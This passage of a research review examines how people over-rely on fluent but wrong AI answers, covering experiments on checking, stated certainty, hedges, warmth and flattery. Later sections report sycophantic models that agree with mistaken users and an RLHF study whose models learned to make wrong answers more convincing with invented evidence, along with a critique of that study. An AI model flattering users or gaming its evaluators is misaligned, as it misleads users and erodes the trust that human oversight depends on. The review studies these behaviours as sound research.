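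As models improve, a user who follows the rule can let more errors through. With an error rate of 10%, the user checks all 100 outputs, which takes 200 minutes, and lets no errors through. With an error rate of 5%, the user stops checking. The expected loss falls to 150 minutes, but five errors get into the finished work. If some of the harm falls on other people, such as the readers of a report, the user may stop checking too early. At an error rate of 1%, a two-minute check is worthwhile only for errors that would lose the user more than 200 minutes.

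Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that errors become harder to detect as models improve, because the outputs are more convincing. Checks would then take longer or find fewer errors, and the threshold would rise further.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that measures that record only the final result cannot distinguish careless users from those who sensibly saved time. To tell the two apart, researchers need to record whether people checked, how long checking took and how serious the consequences of an error would have been for them.

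People do not necessarily become more careful when more is at stake. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points, and raising the stakes did not significantly change this drop.

### Bets and questionnaires

Researchers can measure people's willingness to rely on a model by having them bet on answers they cannot judge for themselves. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people play a trivia game with several AI agents. Players see a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and the beginning of an agent's response, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They can rely on the agent, which earns points if the answer is right and loses points if it is wrong, or say they will look it up later, which earns nothing. If the gain and loss are equal,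 relying on the agent makes sense only when its answer seems more likely right than wrong.

The game hides the answer, so differences in reliance must come from the wording or the setting, not from what players know about Estonia. This also means the game cannot measure whether people would recognize a wrong answer. People interpret hedges differently, so in one experiment each of the 50 participants played with more than one agent, and the researchers compared each person's choices across agents. They told participants that points would not affect their pay, so losing a bet had no consequences outside the game.

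Questionnaires measure attitudes, which may not match behavior. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI," on a seven-point scale. Ratings averaged 4.45 in the group without explanations and 4.40 in the group with them, but the first group adopted correct advice 30% of the time and the second 39%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on a system did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so their reports accounted for 18% of the variation in how often they followed the advice.

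Reported trust and reliance can differ because questionnaires usually measure trust in the system as a whole, while people decide whether to rely on each answer separately. Two users may both rate a model 5 out of 7, but the one who knows the subject will overrule it more often. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) points out that people may trust a system and still rely on themselves because they are accountable for the result. People also cannot take account of errors they never noticed, so a participant who followed eight wrong answers and got no feedback has no reason to lower the rating.

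An experiment by He and colleagues shows why studies should measure both trust and results. In it, 248 people used a language-model agent, a model that plans and carries out tasks, for simulated errands such as booking flights and paying credit-card bills. Letting people edit the plan and step in while the agent worked helped them fix some errors, but it did not make their trust better match whether the outcome was correct. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled participants.

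### Where the wrong answers come from

To measure overreliance, researchers need wrong answers, and they get them in four main ways:

| Source of the errors | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions tell a live model to give wrong answers | A real conversation, with control over which answers are wrong | The model may defend a planted error differently from an ordinary one |
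| Researchers write the wrong answers in advance | Everyone sees the same text, and researchers can change one feature at a time | Participants cannot ask follow-up questions, and the errors may be unlike a model's own |
| Researchers choose questions that the model gets wrong | Real errors in the model's own words | The questions may be unusually hard, and errors come up far too often |
| Errors occur in ordinary use | Real tasks, stakes and error rates | Researchers may not know which outputs are wrong, or what the user would have done alone |

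Planted errors are best for finding causes. If two groups see the same false statement but only one group sees it with a hedge, the hedge is the likely reason for any difference between them. The rate at which people accept planted errors is less informative about ordinary use, because an invented error can be much easier or harder to notice than a real one. In seven of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers simulated the AI altogether.

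*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) studies how users scrutinize outputs in real conversations, where the tasks are their own. But a lack of objection in the conversation does not show that a user relied on the answer, since the user may have checked it elsewhere or never used it.

### What short, paid experiments can show

Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was right on 86% of reviews, but they chose the reviews so that participants saw it fail on half of them. An ordinary set of 16 reviews would have contained only about two errors, too few to measure how often people resist wrong advice. But the choice of reviews largely determines whether the advice appears to help. In the group without explanations, accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after people saw the advice. If the classifier had performed at its normal accuracy, and people had adopted correct advice and resisted wrong advice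 at the same rates, Berger and colleagues' formula gives a final accuracy of about 65%. Accuracy would then have risen by nine points, and the main problem would have been underreliance.

That estimate assumes that people would treat a better adviser the same way. They might adopt more of its advice if they noticed how good it was, or check it less carefully because errors were rare. An experiment with many errors therefore cannot establish how people behave when errors are rare, as they are for most people who ask a leading model routine questions.

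The choice of participants also affects what these studies measure. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct answer, so participants missed out on only 12 cents when they answered wrongly, far less than a professional could lose over an error in a report that carries their name. By the checking rule, such participants have little reason to check carefully. Because they have so little to lose, they may also be rating the system's accuracy more than their trust in it.

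Low stakes probably exaggerate overreliance, but the two-step design may hide some of it, because people who have just committed to an answer may defend it, whereas a chatbot user often asks before forming any opinion. Fogliato and colleagues had people predict whether defendants would be rearrested, either before seeing the advice or only after, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues think this conclusion should be re-examined, because the best achievable scores differed between the two groups. Since low stakes and the two-step design may bias results in opposite directions, such experiments are more reliable for comparing two designs than for estimating how often people at work accept errors.

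Most of these measures also require a single answer that is either right or wrong, so they do not suit long responses that users accept only in part. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking reliance from turn to turn, recording whether users check sources, and measuring how much of the model's text remains in the final version. Counting only the words that remain can mislead, because a user who rewrites nearly everything may still keep the one false claim. To detect that error, researchers have to check which of the model's claims remain in the final version and whether each is true.

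## How often do people follow a fluent answer that is wrong?

People who ask a chatbot for help and get a wrong answer usually accept it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, and found that participants accepted the wrong answer in 73% of such cases.

The participants attempted seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

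In Study 1, 121 people worked on puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to a random selection of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short, confident explanation.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people opened the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
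| Chatbot's answer followed, once opened | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers, all puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot therefore raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 points when the chatbot was wrong (the paper's abstract gives 15).

The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot caused a mistake, because many people who followed its wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. People working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer. If the chatbot made a difference only where people opened it, the 14-point drop in accuracy over all puzzles amounts to about 27 points on the puzzles where they did. By that estimate, about a third of those who followed a wrong answer would have been right without the chatbot.

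The chatbot also made people more confident. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 65.3 among those who worked alone and 77.0 among those with access to the chatbot, although about half its answers were wrong. Receiving more wrong answers from it did not significantly lower people's confidence. In Study 3, which asked for a rating after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Still, a confidence rating 10 points higher went with 22% better odds that the person's answer was correct.

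### Cognitive surrender and offloading

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own judgment with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking about the problem. For example, an analyst who decides which vacancy rates to compare and has a model do the arithmetic is offloading, while one who asks the model whether the rental market is tightening and pastes in the reply has surrendered the judgment.

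Shaw and Nave could not directly observe whether people were surrendering to the chatbot or offloading to it, so they inferred this from the answers. When someone had opened the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

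The data don't fully support these labels. The 73.2% is good evidence of how often people accepted wrong answers, but not of how often they stopped thinking. Someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. The calculation would also leave out anyone who copied a correct answer without reading the explanation.

Like overreliance, surrender can be reasonable. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, their business school's online magazine, that "turning off thought can be a good thing" in many cases, though not in high-stakes areas such as education and health care. The people in Study 1 had little reason to expect a well-known chatbot to be wrong half the time.

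### Time pressure, payment and feedback

Study 2 gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, accuracy was 46.9% with unlimited time and 32.6% with the timer. But people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the timer (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

The timer mainly hurt people who rejected the wrong answer and then had to find the right one. In the pooled data, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and solved the puzzle in 6.2% of cases, and rejected it but failed to solve the puzzle in 13.8%. Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as a wrong answer, so some of these failures may be unanswered puzzles. The chatbot was also most useful under time pressure. When it was right, people who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles, more than double the rate of people working alone with the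 timer.

In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious. The study can't separate the effects of payment and feedback because the same people got both. The feedback also revealed that the chatbot made mistakes.

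Even so, there was no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, relative to how people did alone. With payment and feedback, people solved 64.2% of puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% when it was wrong, a difference of 19 points. In the other group, the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%, a difference of 12 points. These differences are rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot. Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general.

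### Why people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports their five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Little text online describes such details, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always gave a false answer.

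In Study 1a, people without access to the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers showed recorded answers in Study 1b. The rates in that study were 44% without access and 3% with it.

In Study 2, when people were not paid for accuracy, access to the advice raised their average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The fall slightly understates the effect of wrong advice, because one of the three recorded answers about a cartoon turtle said it was green, which the researchers accepted as correct.

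Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because the advice was so bad, the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants had little way of knowing the advice was unreliable. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same questions in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect a correct answer, and people who believe they have the answer have no reason to write "I don't know". The experiments show how readily people treat a fluent answer as knowledge, but not that people lose the ability to recognize what they don't know.

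### What paying for accuracy changed

In Studies 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Studies 3 and 4, these participants saw a reminder of the payoffs at every question. In Study 4, the advice also appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines.

| Study | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without → with advice | Correct, without → with advice |
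|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Paying people for accuracy made them ask for advice less often. In Study 3, they requested it on 4.5 of the six questions with the payment and 5.3 without it. Payment also raised the share of correct answers among people with advice in all three studies. Everyone in Study 4 saw the advice, so the improvement must have come from people rejecting it more often. Payment significantly reduced how much advice lowered accuracy in Studies 3 and 4, but not in Study 2.

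The researchers' main preregistered prediction was that payment would make people decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. No study found a significant weakening, and they conclude that payment and advice act largely independently. That is a fair description in percentage points, since payment in Study 3 raised the rate of declining by 9 points without advice and 6 points with it. But in relative terms, payment raised the rate by about a quarter without advice and more than fourfold with it. The data therefore don't settle whether the two effects are independent. People with advice declined far less often than people without it, whether or not they were paid.

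Participants guessed too often instead of declining to answer, even without the model's advice, and the advice made this much worse. In Study 2, the paid participants without advice got a third of the questions right and nearly half wrong, so many of them would have earned more by declining more often.

### Results that point the other way

None of these experiments compared the chatbot with another source of advice, so they can't show whether people are especially ready to believe a language model. In an experiment from January 2024 that made this comparison, 199 people in the United States answered three hard general-knowledge questions, each shown with a recommended answer. Half saw text written by ChatGPT, and half saw extracts that Google's search engine had picked from websites. Where the advice was meant to be wrong, both versions contained the same false details. After the first question,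 average trust was 5.04 out of 7 for ChatGPT's text and 4.99 for the extracts, and the two groups followed the advice about equally often.

This result is evidence against the idea that a language model's prose is uniquely persuasive. It is consistent with the high rates of following wrong answers, because both groups read fluent text from an AI system. Participants did not know which kind of system had produced the text and could not ask questions.

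In live conversation, people seem more willing to follow a model than a person. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with an adviser who argued for a particular answer. In one of the paper's four experiments, they followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

In another of their experiments, 123 students discussed a question they had been unsure about with the model. They adopted its answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% of the time when it was true, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary chatbot errors, which don't come from instructions to persuade.

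Higher trust in a model does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. They rated ChatGPT as much more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The task had no correct answer. The human and AI advisers who suggested an amount suggested nearly the same one, about £36, so following either would have led to similar donations.

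People may also adopt only part of what an AI recommends. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters who saw a single recommendation gave it a weight of 0.55 if it came from a human expert and 0.65 or 0.55, depending on the system, if it came from an AI. They gave the remaining weight, between a third and a half, to their own estimate. People can compromise like this on a numerical forecast, but they usually have to choose one answer to a puzzle or a question about a film.

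Bad reasoning can also discourage people from following an answer. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. The wrong answers in the puzzle and film experiments came with plausible explanations or details, so readers had less to object to.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

The experiments measure how people respond to a wrong answer when they get one. How often they are misled also depends on how often the model is wrong:

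share of answers that mislead = error rate × share of wrong answers followed

If users follow 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers, they accept 40 errors in every 100 answers when it is wrong half the time. They accept about 10 when its error rate is 12%, roughly that of Claude Fable 5.2 on difficult factual questions, and fewer than 2 when its error rate is 2%.

By the same arithmetic, access to the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first study raised accuracy overall, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People with access solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people working alone. Given the gains and losses in the study, access would lower average accuracy only if the chatbot were wrong on more than about 64% of puzzles. At an error rate of 5%, people with access would solve about 69%. This assumes that people would open and follow a better chatbot exactly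 as often, and that a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good. The second assumption often fails at work, where one false figure can outweigh the benefit of several correct ones.

The 80% figure may not carry over to ordinary use either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. If the same holds for errors in a model's answers, users of a mostly accurate model would catch a smaller share of its errors than people in these experiments did.

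Other features of the experiments may have made errors harder to catch. Shaw and Nave planted the mistakes that people are most inclined to make themselves, and told online participants not to use outside help. Marcoccia and colleagues asked about details that few people remember. A professional who reads a wrong figure about a familiar market may recognize the error from memory, and can look the figure up if in doubt. The rates therefore best describe cases where an error is plausible and the user has little to check it against.

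### Who resists wrong answers

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of following wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments. In Study 1, people one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. But participants filled out the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot and felt confident in the result.

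In Study 1, people who scored high on need for cognition, a liking for effortful thought, opened the chatbot less often and solved more puzzles when it was wrong. Once they had opened it, however, they followed its wrong answers about as often as other participants, so their advantage in that study seems to have come largely from trying the puzzle themselves. Jones and colleagues also found that people with a high need for cognition were best at resisting persuasion, in a study where participants could not avoid the adviser.

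People who did well on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, were much less likely to follow wrong answers in Study 1, but not in Study 2. The pooled analysis found that they resisted wrong answers better, but it compared following a wrong answer with both rejecting it and solving the puzzle. People who are good at puzzles would therefore do better on this measure even if they were no more sceptical of the chatbot.

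Knowing the subject only partly protects people from following a wrong answer. In the unpaid groups of Marcoccia and colleagues' later studies, people without advice answered 27.5% of the film questions correctly, and people with advice 9.2%. Advice was assigned at random, so both groups should have known the films about equally well. The advice therefore reduced correct answers by about two-thirds, although some of those lost would have been lucky guesses.

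People are less likely to give up an answer they are sure of, whether it is right or wrong. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, each additional 10 points of initial confidence lowered by about 11% the odds that the model would change a student's mind. For the first four conversations, the researchers had picked questions on which the students were 91% confident on average. Half of the students' answers to those questions were wrong, so holding firm could also mean relying too little on the model.

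## Which features make a wrong answer convincing?

People's tendency to follow a wrong answer depends on the answer as well as on the reader. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, human advisers persuaded people less often when arguing for a false answer than for a true one, so their false arguments presumably contained signs that they were false. The students who talked to a model adopted its false answers about as often as its true ones. A model can make a wrong answer as long, polished and certain as a right one, and it can agree with a mistaken user as warmly as with a correct one.

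### Fluency and length

Psychologists have found that when a sentence is easy to read, people think it more likely to be true and its author more capable. Daniel Oppenheimer showed the second effect in 2006, when readers rated authors as less intelligent for using needlessly long words. Ease of reading could also explain why assessors in Oliveira and colleagues' study accepted well-written wrong answers, but the answers they compared came from several models and differed in much else.

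Length may also persuade because people who are not thinking hard about an argument can count the reasons instead of judging how good they are. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found in 1984 that people with little personal stake in an issue did roughly this.

The best evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 301 people a model's answers to exam and trivia questions, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Most participants did not know the subjects well, so they had to judge by the text. The researchers then compared participants' confidence with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

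The calibration gap is the difference between how closely a reader's confidence and the model's internal confidence match the model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It has 80% confidence in five of its answers, and four of those are right. It has 40% confidence in the other five, and two of those are right. Its calibration error is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. A reader who gives every answer a 90% chance of being right has a calibration error of 30 percentage points, because only 60% are right. The calibration gap is the difference between these two errors, or 30 points.

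The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and the reader's ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. The model's confidence is higher for the right answer in 12 pairs, equal in 10 and lower in 2, so its discrimination is 17/24, or 0.71. The reader rates all ten answers the same, so every pair is a tie and the reader's discrimination is 0.5, no better than chance. The gap is therefore 0.21.

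With the models' ordinary explanations, participants' discrimination averaged about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so people used to a more reliable model would naturally rate these answers too highly.

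In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. The shortest responses, at about nine words, contained only the answer and a statement of certainty. People's confidence rose with length, but their discrimination between right and wrong answers did not, at 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word responses.

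A short explanation is longer than a nine-word response, but it also gives a reason, which may persuade people whatever its length. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that people judged more answers correct when they saw a model's reasoning or explanation. Comparing short and long explanations is a better test of length, and confidence was also higher for the long ones.

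Steyvers and colleagues found no sign that long explanations help people who consider themselves knowledgeable about a topic, although an expert could in principle benefit from having more claims to check. These participants told right answers from wrong ones about as well as everyone else did, but the researchers did not test what they actually knew.

### Stated certainty

People rely more on a model's answer when it sounds sure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), an earlier paper by some of the REL-A.I. researchers, found that people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". All the listed rates are multiples of 4%, so each probably comes from about 25 choices, and small differences between phrases mean little.

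The effect of a phrase also depends on how confident the model usually sounds. In one REL-A.I. experiment, Zhou and colleagues had people play with one agent that often sounded certain and another that often sounded unsure. Both also used phrases of moderate confidence, such as "I believe it's". People relied on these phrases significantly less when they came from the agent that often sounded certain.

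Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedges on complete answers that people could check. They had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. In two of those three groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", for one group or impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", for the other.

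| Share of questions people answered correctly | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with first-person hedges | AI with impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| When the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges lowered users' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and significantly raised their accuracy. The improvement came from questions the AI got wrong, but users who saw hedged answers still did much worse on those questions than people without AI.

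Impersonal hedges had smaller effects than first-person hedges, and these effects were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording matters, but the two groups with hedges did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, however, the gap between hedged and unhedged answers was larger for impersonal hedges. Agreement was 14 points lower on hedged answers in the impersonal group and 6 points lower in the first-person group. First-person hedges may have made people warier of all the AI's answers. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, 43.6% of the first-person group's answers were correct, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

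When the AI was right, a hedge lowered the share of questions people answered correctly by 3 or 4 points in the first-person group and 12 points in the impersonal group, which the table does not show. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised that share by 8 and 15 points, respectively. The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably helped because they made some people check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. A search will often correct a wrong answer and confirm a right one. Where people cannot check, a random hedge mostly makes them reject more answers, both right and wrong.

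Random hedges also looked useful because the AI was wrong half the time. Random hedges would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong on fewer than about 43% of questions, based on the impersonal group's figures. For the first-person group, the threshold is between 26% and 31%. Leading models are wrong much less often than that on most questions, so a model that hedged without regard to its real uncertainty would probably do more harm than good.

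Hedges help users much more when they mark the doubtful answers. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and hedging an answer lowers the chance that a user accepts it from 90% to 60%. If the model hedges 20 answers at random, about 16 of them will be right and 4 wrong, so the user will reject about five more right answers and only about one more wrong answer than with no hedges. If the model instead hedges the 20 wrong answers, the user will reject about six more wrong answers and no more right ones.

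Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect of matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence. Their participants had seen explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, regardless of the model's confidence. When the researchers kept only the ratings from cases where the wording matched that confidence, both gaps narrowed.

Matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could better tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but they did not know what to choose instead. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is therefore most useful to someone who can look up the correct answer or leave the question open.

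Current models may not provide such well-matched hedges, because confidence faithfulness was weak in the models that researchers have tested.

Hedging can also make a product less attractive. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people's willingness to use the system averaged 3.25 out of 5 without hedges and 2.91 with first-person hedges, although their beliefs about its trustworthiness hardly changed. A developer who wants people to keep using a model therefore has a reason to make it sound certain.

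### Warmth and flattery

A friendly manner may make a model seem more competent and so increase reliance on its answers. In another REL-A.I. experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared two agents that were identical except that one began half its responses with a greeting, such as "I'm happy to help!" People rated the greeting agent 33% warmer and 8% more competent on average, but relied on it only 1.7% more. Reliance differed by up to 30% between people who thought the greeting made the agent more competent and people who thought the opposite. This 30% difference is a correlation, and people rated the agents after the game, so some may have rated an agent as competent because they had relied on it.

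Unlike friendliness, flattery can change what an answer says. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them even when they are wrong. When a model repeats a user's false belief, the user may mistake this for independent confirmation.

The evidence on whether people trust models that agree with them is mixed. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. For each question, participants gave a first answer and then a final one. In between, they had to consult a chatbot on the first question and could choose whether to on the other two. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever the user said. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 consulted it and followed its answer every time, compared with 29 of the 50 with the flattering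 version.

Even the figure of 29 may overstate reliance on the flattering version, because that version agreed with people's first answers. Anyone who consulted it and then kept their own answer counted as following it. Carro told half of each group the correct answers after each question. Of the people who had the flattering version and were not told the answers, 16 followed it throughout, and 15 of those 16 called its responses unreliable.

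In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people read responses to conflicts between individuals, and some of the responses took the user's side. These sycophantic responses raised ratings of trust in the model's performance by 0.46 points, from about 4.7, and ratings of the wish to use it again by 0.82 points. They also made people more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

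Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of a more recent model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly flattering, and one to be strongly flattering. The ordinary version had no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard. Average trust was 3.73 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the ordinary one. People also rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these ratings.

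In a separate test with no human participants, the researchers repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 60% and the strongly flattering one with 9%. The people who trusted the accuracy-first version less had discussed matters of opinion with it, so they never saw this advantage.

Differences in design can explain much of the disagreement between these studies. Carro used factual questions, and the flattering version of the model agreed with people's mistakes. Half the participants then learned the correct answers, and reported trust in the flattering version fell significantly only in that half. Disputes and policy questions have no answer key that could show users the flattering model was wrong.

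The studies also used different baselines. The 2025 study compared flattery with a model that did not take the user's side, while Naveed and Fain compared it with an ordinary version that was already quite sycophantic. In tests with two possible answers, that version agreed with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of cases, when a neutral model would score about 50%. Making such a model more flattering may bring little further benefit.

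Carro's chatbot also flattered users so heavily that many participants noticed something was wrong, though they might have missed subtler agreement. Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone rather than its disagreement. A model that corrects people respectfully might therefore lose less trust than these ratings suggest.

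A model that agrees with the user can do harm even when a question has a right answer. Naveed and Fain cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for novices to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

### Training on human approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on raters' preferences, can reward answers for looking right, so a model can improve its score by making wrong answers look better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens without anyone intending it.

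The researchers used two tasks. In one, a small model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a small coding model wrote programs to solve set problems. Having people judge every output during training was too expensive, so programs scored the outputs. For the reading task, the scoring program was trained on earlier human judgments. For the coding task, the program rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests, because human evaluators had also relied on a few simple tests.

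Wen and colleagues then had people judge outputs from before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
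|---|---|---|
| Reading, scored by general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, scored by judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, scored by two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The model's real accuracy barely improved. The evaluators had not become careless, since they took the full three minutes on the reading questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

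The reading model's arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The wrong programs often passed all the tests evaluators wrote. They had also become harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests. A wrong answer can therefore be convincing because it is hard to follow, which is the opposite of what psychological research on reading ease would predict.

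Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scoring program did not receive the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. Under these conditions, the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation, but their paper had not mentioned these restrictions.

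Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the reading experiment with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had not improved in the original experiment. They also found that the software for the programming experiment had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, but they did not correct and rerun that experiment. The length limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

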